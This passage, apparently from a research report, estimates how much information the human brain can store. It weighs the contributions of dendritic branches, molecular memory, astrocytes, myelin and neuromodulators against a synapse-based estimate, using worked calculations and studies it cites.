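If the neuron only adds up its inputs, all that matters is how many of its s = m × k synapses come from each axon. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the number of distinct neurons is

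C(s + d − 1, s).

If the branches work separately, each branch can have B = C(k + d − 1, k) different sets of inputs, and the number of distinct neurons is

C(B + m − 1, m).

The base-2 logarithm of each number gives the capacity in bits. (The full model has a second set of branches that opposes firing, which doubles both capacities and leaves their ratio unchanged.) For a neuron with 10,000 synapses, the formulas give these capacities in bits per synapse:

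| Axons | No separate branches | 100 branches | 1,000 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.24 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |

With 400 axons and 1,000 branches, the gain is 23-fold. Poirazi and Mel also trained both kinds of neuron to sort random patterns into two classes, and the branched one learned about 15 times as many patterns at the same 2% error rate. Training repeatedly replaced a poorly performing synapse with one from a randomly chosen axon, then kept or rejected the replacement depending on how it changed the error rate across all the training patterns. That information would be hard to make available to a real synapse.

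Much of the gain comes from starting with a low capacity. With 400 axons, each axon makes an average of 25 synapses on the neuron, and those 25 are interchangeable if the neuron has no separate branches. If 10,000 axons make an average of one synapse each, 1,000 branches increase capacity only fivefold, and 100 branches increase it fourfold. Lauditi and colleagues put the number of branches on a pyramidal neuron at tens to hundreds, so 100 is the more realistic figure.

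The number of branches that can act independently may be smaller still. Simulations of neurons from the upper layers of the cortex suggest that a human cell could produce about 25 NMDA spikes at once without them interfering with each other, and a rat cell about 14. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* treats these counts as a lower bound, because many more branches could act separately if their spikes came at different times.

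Poirazi and Mel's model also lets every axon reach every branch, which real axons can't do. The earlier wiring estimate allowed for this, and counted 1.5 bits per synapse instead of the maximum of 3.2 on the assumption that exact positions don't matter. Separate branches could therefore add at most 1.7 bits to the 4.5 bits per synapse already counted, an increase of 38%.

The gain in what a neuron can recall is harder to estimate. Lauditi and colleagues calculated how many random patterns a neuron could learn to answer with a spike or no spike if only its excitatory synapses could change. Without separate branches, the limit is one pattern per synapse when half the inputs are active and half the answers are spikes. (Gardner's limit is two because it allows weights of either sign.) Realistic branches raise the limit without adding any weights, though how much depends strongly on the inhibition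 reaching the dendrites. These limits are probably too high, because the calculation uses an approximation that theorists expect to give only an upper bound.

Adding more branches may increase capacity only a little. In an older model whose branches switch between two outputs, capacity grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of branches, so going from 10 branches to 100 increases it by 41%.

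As with Gardner's limit, a brain would need a way to find the right weights. *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation* (Bicknell and Häusser, 2021) derives a rule for adjusting interacting synapses and shows that simulated neurons can use it to learn nonlinear tasks. Separate branches could therefore be useful for learning, but how much they add to a real brain's memory is unknown.

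### How hard it is to imitate one neuron

Another line of research measures a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a 2021 study by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They fed random input spikes to a detailed simulation of one pyramidal neuron from the rat cortex for more than 200 hours of simulated time, and trained artificial networks to predict its output to the millisecond.

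Only networks with five to eight layers were accurate enough. One of them had seven layers of 128 units and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the complexity therefore came from the interaction between these receptors and the shape of the dendrites. Beniaguev calls the network's size an upper bound, since a smaller one might be just as accurate.

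*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller model that met the same standard of accuracy on the same simulated data. The model keeps a running internal state, as a neuron does, and needed 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first groups neighbouring inputs into branches needed 8,000.

*What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, July 2026) compared human neurons with rat neurons. The researchers simulated 12 neurons from each species, three from each of four parts of the cortex, and trained the same three-layer network to imitate each one. They gave a neuron a higher functional complexity index when the network imitated it less accurately. The index averaged 0.38 for the human neurons and 0.22 for the rat neurons.

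The index is based on the AUC, which is the chance that the network gives a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page with the team's trained networks, gives the formula, which simplifies to

index = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2.

An index of 0.38 corresponds to an AUC of 0.994, and 0.22 to an AUC of 0.997. The network therefore put the two milliseconds in the wrong order about 0.6% of the time for a typical human neuron and 0.3% for a typical rat neuron. The lowest human score (0.31) is above the highest rat score (0.25), but the network imitated both kinds of neuron well.

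Total dendritic area alone explained 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses also contributed to the gap between the species, which shrank but remained statistically significant when Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 neurons rat synapses. The simulated human synapses had NMDA receptors that responded more steeply to voltage than the rat ones, but the researchers acknowledge conflicting evidence on whether real human receptors do. They also left out the other voltage-sensitive channels in the dendrites, because few models of these have been checked against experiments.

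The index depends on which network is used to imitate the neurons, although their ranking stayed much the same with two-layer and seven-layer networks. *The secret to human cognition* (Dolan, 2026) reports the result as evidence that human neurons have much greater computational power, but the result is weaker evidence about memory.

### Why a complex neuron may not store more

The researchers built the simulated neurons from the shapes of real cells and measured properties of channels and synapses, and never trained them on a task. So all the complexity that the networks had to imitate was there before any learning.

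A process can be hard to imitate and still contain very little information. A few lines of code can generate a sequence of numbers that looks random, and a network trained on it might never learn to predict the next number. Conversely, a neuron that only added up 10,000 weighted inputs would be easy to imitate, but its weights could hold 30,000 bits if each held 3.

The parameter counts also depend as much on the model imitating the neuron as on the neuron itself. If each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons counted as 10 million parameters, the cortex would have 1.6 × 10¹⁷ parameters. At 8,000 parameters per neuron, the same neurons would total 1.3 × 10¹⁴, lower by a factor of 1,250.

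Many neurons could also share one description. Beniaguev suggests that learning mainly changes the input layer of the network that imitates a neuron, which represents the synapses, while the deeper layers stay fixed and describe how that type of neuron works. He estimates that there are hundreds of neuron types. Storing 10 million parameters of 16 bits each for 500 types would take 8 × 10¹⁰ bits, less than 0.01% of the estimated 9 × 10¹⁴ bits of physical capacity.

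One reply is that neurons of the same type differ in shape, so a shared description can't be exact. The three human neurons from layer 6 of the cortex had indices of 0.31, 0.33 and 0.40. But these differences count as stored information only if experience produced them, and genes and chance during development could explain much of the variation.

The model by Spieler and colleagues needed 10 to 20 changing variables to imitate the neuron accurately, and the most useful ones faded over about 25 milliseconds. Like short-term plasticity, these variables are part of the brain's working state, not its long-term storage.

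### Changes in excitability

A neuron's excitability is how readily it fires in response to a given input. It depends on the number and properties of the ion channels in the neuron's membrane, and experience can change it. Beniaguev notes that such changes, and changes in the strength of whole branches, might alter the deeper layers of the network that imitates the neuron. If so, some of what he treats as fixed would be learned.

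The number of neurons limits how much this could add. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had 20 independent settings, there would be 1.7 × 10¹² in total, fewer than one for every 100 synapses. At 3 bits each, they would hold 5 × 10¹² bits, about 0.6% of the physical capacity already counted. Even 200 settings per neuron would add only 6%. (The 20 is an illustration, and many settings probably change together, which would lower the total.)

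A change in excitability alters the neuron's response to all its inputs at once, so it can still have a large effect on behaviour, but it can't store different information about each input.

### Memory in molecules

The psychologist Charles Gallistel argues that synapses are the wrong kind of memory for much of what brains do. An animal that learns how long to wait or how far it has walked has to store a number and use it later in a calculation. In his view, nobody has explained how synaptic weights could hold a number in a form the brain can read back. He thinks a molecule inside the neuron is a better candidate. RNA, for example, has four possible bases at each position, so a strand could hold 2 bits per base.

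Supporters of this view often cite a 2014 experiment by Johansson and colleagues. An animal can learn to blink at a fixed delay after a signal, just before a puff of air reaches its eye. As it learns, certain Purkinje cells in the cerebellum start to pause their firing at the right moment. The researchers replaced the signal and the puff with electrical stimulation of the axons leading to these cells, and the cells still learned to pause at the right time. Since the stimulation didn't mark the passing of time, they concluded that the timing came from inside the cell.

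The experiment seriously challenges the idea that all learning consists of changes in synaptic weights. But it doesn't identify the molecule responsible, and the memory it demonstrates is small. If a cell could learn any delay from a tenth of a second to one second, in steps of 10%, it would store one of about 24 values, or 4.6 bits. One such delay in each of the brain's neurons would add 4 × 10¹¹ bits, less than 0.05% of the physical capacity already counted.

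Other proposals suggest that neurons store information in chemical marks on DNA, which can keep genes switched on or off for long periods. If learning could independently switch 1,000 genes in every neuron, the marks would hold 8.6 × 10¹³ bits, about a tenth of the existing estimate. But genes often switch in groups, which would lower this total. The marks may also just help the cell maintain changes at its synapses, in which case they add little information.

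The claim that RNA carries memories rests partly on work from David Glanzman's laboratory. In 2018, his group reported that injecting untrained sea slugs with RNA from trained ones made a defensive reflex last longer, as training does. But this is a general change in sensitivity, so it doesn't show that RNA can carry a detailed memory.

A neuron has enough room for molecular memory. Matching the brain's estimated physical capacity would take about 10,500 bits per neuron, which would fit in a single RNA strand of about 5,200 bases. But nobody knows of a mechanism that could write a pattern of activity into chosen positions on such a molecule, find the right record later and turn it back into spikes quickly enough for recall. Even with such a mechanism, a neuron could retrieve only a little of the record at a time, because its output would still be spikes.

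It makes sense to leave molecular storage out of the estimate until someone finds such a mechanism, though finding one could raise physical capacity severalfold. Excitability adds too little to matter. For dendritic branches, a multiplier of 1.2 includes about half of the possible 38% gain and brings physical capacity to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits. Applying the same multiplier to retrievable capacity gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bits, but that figure is closer to a guess. The gain in retrievable capacity could be zero if the brain can't control which branch an input reaches, or as much as fourfold if it can do so as freely as in Poirazi and Mel's model.

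## What glial cells add

Glial cells don't fire spikes, and researchers long saw them mainly as support for neurons. Some researchers now argue that astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help to store memories. An estimate based only on neurons and synapses could therefore be too low if astrocytes hold information of their own, but not if they only control how synapses use the information already stored there.

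### How many there are

The ratio of glia to neurons in the human brain is about one to one. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 84 billion non-neuronal cells, most of them glia, and 86 billion neurons. Many textbooks state that glia outnumber neurons by ten to one, and some works put the ratio at 50 to one. *Appropriate Scaffold Selection for CNS Tissue Engineering* traces the error to people applying counts from parts of the cortex to the whole brain.

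Astrocytes are a minority of the glia. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports counts from the neocortex of 13 men and 18 women. The men averaged 7.8 billion astrocytes and the women 4.8 billion. Oligodendrocytes, the glia that insulate axons, were about four times as common.

Each astrocyte occupies its own territory, and its thin branches wrap around the synapses there. According to *Astrocytes, Noradrenaline, α1-Adrenoreceptors, and Neuromodulation*, up to 90% of synapses in the mouse cortex have an astrocyte branch next to them.

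Published figures for the number of synapses per astrocyte differ tenfold. Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025), in *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, say that one astrocyte can contact more than a million, while Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, put the number at about 100,000. Both look too high for an average cell in the human neocortex. Dividing Tang's 165 trillion synapses, a figure from men's brains, by 7.8 billion astrocytes gives about 21,000 each. Some astrocytes may be far larger than average, but the average could be a million only if nearly 50 astrocytes contacted each synapse.

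### Calcium signals

When astrocytes respond to neurons, the calcium level inside the astrocytes changes. *Characterization of the Astrocyte Calcium Response to Norepinephrine* describes the main way this happens. A neurotransmitter or neuromodulator binds to a receptor on the astrocyte, the receptor causes the cell to make a small molecule called IP3, and IP3 opens channels that let calcium out of a store inside the cell. The rise in calcium can stay within a small part of one branch or spread through the whole cell.

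When calcium rises in an astrocyte, the cell can change nearby synapses. It may release chemicals such as glutamate or ATP, and it may also change how it clears neurotransmitter from around the synapse or alter the concentration of ions there, which affects how easily neurons fire.

Astrocytes' calcium responses take from several hundred milliseconds to minutes, according to Kozachkov and colleagues, whereas a spike lasts about a millisecond. But the calcium responses are far too brief to hold a memory for months. Like short-term plasticity, they are part of the brain's working state. If astrocytes store anything for long, they must do it through something more durable, such as changes in which genes are active or how their branches connect.

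### Noradrenaline acts through astrocytes

Noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage), a neuromodulator that brainstem neurons release across much of the brain, gives a clear example of astrocytes changing synapses. Neuroscientists had generally assumed that it acts on neurons directly. Lefton and colleagues tested this in slices of mouse hippocampus, where noradrenaline weakens synapses by making axons less likely to release neurotransmitter.

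The researchers used a virus to delete the relevant receptor from neurons. The virus reached almost 90% of them, yet noradrenaline weakened the synapses as much as before. When they deleted the receptor from astrocytes instead, the effect disappeared. Further tests pointed to a chain of events in which noradrenaline raises calcium throughout the astrocyte, ATP outside the cells turns into adenosine, and adenosine acts on the incoming axons. A treatment that cut the calcium response by 75% reduced the effect on synapses to about a fifth of its usual size, and an enzyme that breaks down adenosine eliminated the effect.

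*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* reports a similar chain in zebrafish larvae. When a larva's actions have no effect, noradrenaline first excites its circuits and then suppresses its behaviour. The suppression depends on ATP from the fish's equivalent of astrocytes.

Neither result involves storage. In the mouse experiment, synapses weakened within 20 seconds after the researchers began stimulating the noradrenaline axons and recovered within two minutes after they stopped. A signal that spreads through a whole astrocyte also reaches thousands of synapses at once, so it can weaken them all but can't record something different about each.

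### Astrocytes that respond to a particular memory

Stronger evidence that astrocytes take part in memory comes from experiments on c-Fos, a protein that cells make after they have been active. Researchers use c-Fos to find the neurons that belong to an engram. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall* describes a 2024 *Nature* study in which Williamson, Deneen and colleagues applied the same idea to astrocytes.

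Researchers gave mice mild foot shocks in a chamber, and the mice learned to freeze when they returned to it. Ninety minutes after the shocks, 2% to 3% of astrocytes in the hippocampus contained c-Fos. Over the whole experiment, a genetic label marked 10% to 20% of astrocytes in two parts of the hippocampus. Synapses of engram neurons surrounded the marked cells.

When the researchers later activated the marked astrocytes in a neutral setting, the mice froze. Activating other astrocytes had no effect. The marked cells also had more of a protein called NFIA, and mice without NFIA in those cells couldn't recall the fear memory. They could still recall other memories, according to a summary by Texas Children's Hospital in Houston.

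This shows that the astrocytes' influence is specific to a memory, but they could have that influence without storing the memory's content. Activating the marked astrocytes made the engram neurons more active, so the neurons could have supplied everything the mice recalled. The NFIA experiment supports this reading. Mice without the protein still recalled the fear when the researchers activated the engram neurons directly, so the memory had survived, but the mice had lost the normal way of reaching it. Sheena Josselyn, a memory researcher who was not involved, compared the astrocytes to a pointer that shows where the engram is.

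### A trace that lasts for days

In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025) followed astrocytes across the whole mouse brain. They engineered mice so that any astrocyte that switched on the *Fos* gene in the roughly six hours after a drug injection became permanently fluorescent. The mice spent three days getting used to a chamber, then received three shocks in it. Some got the drug just after the shocks, and others after returning to the chamber the next day.

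Mice that had only received the shocks had hardly any more marked astrocytes than mice that had received none. Mice that recalled the shocks the next day had many more, especially in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. To explain the delay, the researchers measured the astrocytes' receptors for noradrenaline. One type roughly doubled within 90 minutes of the shocks, stayed high for three days and was back to normal by day 14. The shocks had therefore primed the astrocytes to respond more strongly the next time. The astrocytes also needed two signals at once to respond. Few switched on *Fos* when the researchers stimulated only the brain's main source of noradrenaline or only neurons in the amygdala, but many did when the researchers stimulated both.

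Blocking signals in the astrocytes that recall had marked made the mice freeze less at a second recall. In another experiment, the team gave amygdala astrocytes extra noradrenaline receptors and trained the mice with a single shock. These mice froze a normal amount at the first recall but more at the second. After three shocks, they also froze more than normal mice in a different chamber, so their memory had become less precise. (The Transmitter notes that the extra receptors were in all the amygdala's astrocytes, not just the marked ones.)

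Dewa and colleagues conclude that the astrocytes may not encode the experience directly, because interfering with them didn't change the first recall. The extra-receptor experiment is the better evidence for this, because the blocking experiment targeted cells that the first recall had marked and so could hardly have affected that recall. They suggest instead that the astrocytes keep a temporary record that something important happened, which lets a repeated experience stabilise the memory. Such a record would affect which memories last, but it fades within days or weeks and needn't contain any details of the event.

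The two studies also disagree about when astrocytes respond. Williamson's team found c-Fos in hippocampal astrocytes soon after the shocks, but Dewa's team didn't. They suspected the results differed because the chamber was new to Williamson's mice. When they skipped the three days of familiarisation, they too found widespread *Fos* in astrocytes, including in the hippocampus. Some of the cells that Williamson's team marked may therefore have been responding to a new place rather than to the link between the place and the shock.

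### Storage or access

Researchers still disagree about whether astrocytes belong to the engram. In *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’*, Brzostowicki (2026) reports several of their views. Marta Navarrete calls astrocytes "necessary and also sufficient for memory", while Jun Nagai, who led the Dewa study, thinks it is too early to include them.

Navarrete's team studied reward instead of fear. They trained mice to associate a flash of light with sugar water from two dispensers, and marked the astrocytes that became active in the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes reward. Reactivating those astrocytes strengthened the mice's existing preference for one dispenser, and silencing them made the mice visit the two more evenly. This helps answer Ciaran Murphy-Royal's worry that in fear experiments, memory may be confused with emotional state. But the study has the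 same limitation as Williamson's, because the preference could be stored in neurons whose activity the astrocytes adjust.

A better test would activate the marked astrocytes while silencing the surrounding neurons, but Nagai says researchers don't yet have a tool that controls astrocytes with precise enough timing. Even with such a tool, the result might be hard to interpret. Murphy-Royal points out that an animal can't freeze if the neurons that make it freeze are silent, so a failure to freeze wouldn't show that the astrocytes had stored nothing.

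Some changes in astrocytes seem to persist. *Spatial transcriptomics reveal neuron–astrocyte synergy in long-term memory* found lasting changes in gene activity in astrocytes near engram neurons, and showed that at least one of the genes involved is essential for forming long-term memories. If experience determines these changes, they could count as storage. But gene activity is largely a property of a whole cell, so the number of cells limits how much it can store, as it does for neurons' excitability.

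If learning marked a random 15% of astrocytes, the pattern of marks would hold 0.61 bits per astrocyte. By comparison, the roughly 20,000 synapses around an average astrocyte have a physical capacity of about 108,000 bits, at 5.4 bits each (3 bits for weight, multiplied by 1.5 for plasticity and 1.2 for dendritic branches). Even if each of the brain's 84 billion non-neuronal cells had 20 independent 3-bit settings, together they would hold only 5 × 10¹² bits, or 0.5% of the brain's estimated physical capacity. Astrocytes could add much more only if their individual branches stored information separately.

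### A model in which astrocytes store memories

Kozachkov and colleagues propose a way for branches to do this. Their model has N neurons, a synapse between every pair, and one astrocyte with a branch at every synapse. Calcium in a branch affects the strength of its synapse. It also affects calcium in the other branches, by an amount that can differ for each pair.

These couplings between branches are where the model stores its memories. Write T(ij,kl) for the coupling between the branch at the synapse joining neurons i and j and the branch at the synapse joining neurons k and l. To store a set of patterns, the model sets

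T(ij,kl) = sum over all patterns of xᵢ × xⱼ × xₖ × xₗ

where xᵢ is the state of neuron i in a pattern. If active neurons count as +1 and inactive ones as −1, each pattern raises the coupling by one unit when the four states multiply to +1 and lowers it by one otherwise. This is Hopfield's rule with four neurons in place of two. During recall, each neuron then responds to combinations of three other neurons, which makes it easier to tell similar patterns apart.

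The number of patterns the network can hold grows as N³, but only as N in Hopfield's network. Leaving out constant factors, 100 neurons could store a million patterns instead of 100. Kozachkov and colleagues divide the number of patterns by the number of "compute units", which are the network's neurons, synapses and astrocyte branches. There are about 2N² of these, or 20,000 in the example, so the number of patterns per unit grows in proportion to N.

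Counting compute units leaves out the couplings. With 100 neurons, the model has 100⁴ = 100 million couplings, and the million patterns it can store contain 100 bits each, or 100 million bits in total. The model therefore stores about one bit per coupling, which is no great improvement on what Hopfield's network stores per synapse. Its total capacity is larger because it has 10,000 times as many adjustable numbers.

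Kozachkov and colleagues make the same point with a formula. To store K patterns, each branch needs roughly K/N adjustable couplings. Storing N patterns takes only about one coupling per branch, and the branches don't need to communicate. Storing N³ patterns takes N² couplings per branch, enough to link each branch directly to every other. So the extra capacity depends on the assumption that an astrocyte can learn a separate coupling for each of a huge number of branch pairs.

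Nobody has shown that astrocytes can do this. Calcium does pass between branches, but ordinary diffusion would mostly link neighbours, and couplings set by diffusion aren't learned. Each coupling would also have to change according to the activity of four neurons and then stay unchanged for months or years. The simulations show that the equations work as a memory, but they don't test whether real astrocytes follow them. In one, the network stored 25 images using the rule above, and the researchers showed it recalling four of them. In another, a version of the network learned through backpropagation to fill in images missing about 40% of their pixels.

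One testable prediction of the model is that blocking the movement of calcium inside astrocytes would badly impair recall. But recall might also suffer if astrocytes only regulate synapses, since they do so partly through calcium. The experiment could count against the model, but impaired recall wouldn't show whether astrocytes store memories or only help the brain access them.

Astrocytes could also be useful in this model without storing anything. If every coupling has the same value, the network approximates self-attention, a central operation in the transformers behind current language models.

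### Two upper limits

The simplest way for astrocyte branches to add capacity is for each to hold one lasting value of its own. If every synapse had such a value in addition to its weight, the number of variables would double, an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The gain in bits would probably be smaller. If 90% of synapses had a branch and each branch held 3 bits, physical capacity would rise from 5.4 to 8.1 bits per synapse, a factor of 1.5.

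Learnable couplings have no such tight limit. The table assumes that each synapse has one branch and that each coupling holds one bit, shared by the two branches it connects.

| What astrocytes store | Extra bits per synapse | Physical capacity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 settings in every non-neuronal cell | 0.03 | 1.005 |
| One 3-bit value at 90% of synapses | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Couplings from each branch to 10 others | 5 | 1.9 |
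| Couplings between all branches, 20,000 per astrocyte | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| Couplings between all branches, 1 million per astrocyte | 500,000 | 93,000 |

The last two rows would make every other factor in the estimate unimportant, but they are hard to reconcile with the space available. An astrocyte with 20,000 branches would need 200 million couplings. The neocortex has about 76,000 cubic micrometres of volume per astrocyte in men, so each cubic micrometre would have to contain about 2,600 separately adjustable couplings. A cubic micrometre contains only 0.28 synapses on average. Couplings to a few neighbouring branches are more physically plausible, and they would add about as much as one extra value at each synapse.

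There is little direct evidence even for that extra value. Bartol and colleagues sorted the spines in their block of rat hippocampus by their contact with glia. On some spines, a glial branch had engulfed a small projection. Others had glia around them, glia nearby but not touching, or none close by. In each group, the distribution of spine-head volumes was statistically indistinguishable from that of all the spines together.

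This lack of a relationship leaves room for an astrocyte variable that is independent of spine size, since one that simply followed spine size would add no information. But it provides no evidence that having an astrocyte nearby affects what a synapse has learned. Because the study measured position, it also can't rule out a lasting chemical state inside the astrocyte branch that affects the synapse.

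### Myelin

Oligodendrocytes wrap many axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that makes spikes travel faster. *The Networking Brain* notes that the wrapping is discontinuous, so its length and thickness could in principle differ from one stretch of axon to the next. Experiments in mice have linked the formation of new myelin to learning motor skills. Changes in myelin alter when spikes arrive, and so could affect which inputs reach a neuron at the same time. A lasting change produced by learning would therefore count as storage.

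Learned changes in myelin would still add little capacity, because each stretch of myelin affects all the synapses beyond it in the same way. If every neuron had an axon with 100 stretches of myelin, and learning could set each stretch independently to one of eight thicknesses, the myelin would hold 2.6 × 10¹³ bits, about 2% of the estimated physical capacity. This estimate is generous because many axons have no myelin.

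### A multiplier for glia

A reasonable multiplier for all glial cells is 1, with a range of 1 to 2. The central value is 1 because experiments so far fit the view that astrocytes control access to memories and help to stabilise them. The upper end allows for astrocytes storing one lasting value at each synapse, with as much information as the synapse itself holds, or storing information in couplings between neighbouring branches. Couplings between all of an astrocyte's branches, like molecular memory inside neurons, are best left out until someone finds a mechanism. Physical capacity therefore stays at about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits and retrievable capacity at about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bits.

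## What neuromodulators and other signals outside the synapse add

Noradrenaline is one of many neuromodulators, chemicals whose effects spread beyond a single synapse. It can weaken thousands of synapses at once by acting through astrocytes. Neuromodulators can also switch a circuit between functions and control when its synapses can change. They may even store information themselves, which is the only one of these effects that would add to the brain's capacity.

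### How neuromodulators work

An ordinary neurotransmitter crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres, opens channels in the receiving neuron and stops acting within a fraction of a second. Neurons often release dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin, acetylcholine and neuropeptides (short chains of amino acids) outside the synapse. These chemicals may diffuse over long distances and break down more slowly, according to *Neuroendocrine modulation sustains the C. elegans forward motor state*. Many of their receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening a channel directly. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that the effects of such receptors begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

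*Neuromodulation and Individuality* describes how neuromodulators change a neuron's excitability, and therefore how it responds to ordinary neurotransmitters. They often can't make the neuron fire by themselves.

Like a signal that spreads through a whole astrocyte, a neuromodulator can't signal to each synapse separately. Carlsmith cites evidence that neuropeptides reach receptors hundreds of micrometres away. At the synaptic density that Tang's team measured, a sphere with a radius of 100 micrometres contains about 1.2 million synapses. If a neuropeptide has eight distinguishable concentrations, its level carries 3 bits, however many synapses it affects, while the weights of those 1.2 million synapses have a physical capacity of about 3.5 million bits.

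### One circuit with several functions

Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A with a weight of 2 and B with a weight of 3, and fires when its input reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 4, it fires only if both are active. If a neuromodulator lowers the threshold to 3, B alone is enough, and at 2, either one is enough. The neuron can therefore compute three different functions, but learning can change only the two weights, so it can't set the three functions independently.

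Something similar happens in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 25 to 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach. It produces a fast rhythm for pumping and filtering food and a slower one for chewing it. *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* notes that the circuits keep working outside the animal, so researchers can add one chemical at a time. *Women in Neuroscience* recounts how Eve Marder used this preparation to challenge the idea that fixed connections produce a fixed output.

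More than 30 substances modulate the ganglion, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*. Dopamine alone changes several of the neurons' ion currents, the strength of their synapses and the part of the axon where spikes begin. *Dopamine*, a review of circuits that control movement, describes how such changes can make a neuron join a different rhythm. Blitz (2023) reports in *Neural circuit regulation by identified modulatory projection neurons* that the resulting patterns last from seconds to hours, but cautions that adding a chemical to the bath around the neurons doesn't always have the same effect as its release by a neuron.

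If each of 30 substances could be either present or absent, there would be about a billion combinations, but specifying which one is present would take only 30 bits. That information disappears when the chemicals do. The behaviour that each combination produces depends on the circuit's existing connections and receptors. Similarly, a language model can respond differently to each of a billion prompts without gaining any parameters.

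Some differences between circuits may also have no effect on what they do. Carlsmith describes a study that simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crab's faster circuit, and versions with very different synapses and neurons produced similar rhythms. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* found that moderate concentrations of several neuromodulators together reduced the differences in rhythm between individual crabs. So counting every possible setting of a circuit can overstate the information in its output.

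### Controlling when synapses learn

Neuromodulators can also affect how much synapses change. In a three-factor learning rule, a common model of this effect, the change in a synapse's weight is

learning rate × neuromodulator level × sending neuron's activity × receiving neuron's activity.

If the learning rate is 0.1 and both neurons have an activity of 1, the weight rises by 0.1 when the neuromodulator level is 1 and doesn't change when the level is 0. If the sending neuron is silent, the weight doesn't change at either level. The neuromodulator can therefore reach every synapse in a region while the stored memory remains specific, because the pattern of activity determines which synapses change.

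This could greatly affect what a brain learns. If dopamine rises after a success, for example, the brain can preferentially store what led to it. But the rule puts the new information in the synaptic weights, which the estimate already counts. The neuromodulator is closer to an artificial network's learning rate, which controls training but isn't one of the parameters the network learns.

### Signals missing from the worm's wiring diagram

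The most complete map of these signals comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 2,300 synaptic connections. In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) combined data on which neurons make each neuropeptide, which neurons have a receptor for it, and where the neurons are. They selected 92 pairings of a neuropeptide gene and a receptor gene, from laboratory tests of more than 55,000 possible pairings, in which the receptor responded to a low concentration of the neuropeptide. They counted one neuron as connected to another if it made a neuropeptide that the other could detect and their branches ran through the same bundle.

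On this definition, neuropeptides link 34% of all possible pairs of neurons, while synapses link 2.5%. Only 5% of the neuropeptide connections have a chemical synapse between the same two neurons. One type of neuron has no chemical synapses but exchanges neuropeptide signals with much of the nervous system.

The map's roughly 31,000 connections are not independent, because they follow from which of at most 111 genes are active in each of 302 neurons. A table of that activity has about 33,500 yes-or-no entries. It would also determine which of the 92 combinations links each pair of neurons, and there are more than 8 million possible links when each combination is counted separately. In a larger brain, possible connections would outnumber table entries by far more, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of neurons, while the number of entries grows only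 in proportion to it. The map also combines data from different worms, so it describes a pattern they share, and most of that pattern is presumably inherited.

The map shows which signals are possible but not which ones have an effect. To find out, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording activity across the head (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*). Of the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured, 1,310 passed a strict test for a reliable response.

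A model based on the wiring diagram predicted response sizes less accurately than guessing the same average for every pair of neurons. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements improved the predictions, but they remained poor. The researchers then tested mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators normally. The wiring model fitted the mutants better than normal worms, though still poorly, so these signals account for only part of the mismatch.

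One neuron, RID, produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it doesn't connect to directly. Those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons in which one responded to the other in normal worms but not in mutants, about 4% of the reliable connections. Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. Signals within the 53 pairs were about as fast as those within other pairs, and some neuromodulator signals took effect in less than a second.

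The atlas is strong evidence that a map of synapses isn't enough to predict a worm's neural activity. It provides no evidence that the signals missing from the map store information, because the study didn't test whether experience had set them. The worm may also be a poor guide to the speed of these signals in people, since chemicals have much further to diffuse in a human brain.

### Storage in receptors

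Neuromodulators could add capacity if learning made lasting changes to the number of receptors on a neuron. *C. elegans* has about 150 genes for known or predicted neuropeptide receptors, and Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues say humans have a similar number. If learning could independently set the number of receptors of 100 types in each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, there would be 8.6 × 10¹² settings. At 3 bits each, they would hold 2.6 × 10¹³ bits, about 2% of the estimated physical capacity of 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits.

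This bound is generous, and it overlaps with the earlier allowance for learned excitability, because many receptors change how readily a neuron fires. If a neuron's type determines its receptors, the settings hold almost no learned information. With 500 types and 100 settings per type, the whole brain would need only 50,000 values.

*Storage and erasure of behavioural experiences at the single neuron level* describes a possible case of neurons storing information in their internal state. In snails with previous experience of land, neurons that control crawling stayed internally excited even while outside signals inhibited them. The snails became active faster when researchers returned them to land. If that state lasts, it counts as a memory, but storing a general readiness to crawl takes only a few bits per neuron.

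### Electrical synapses and electric fields

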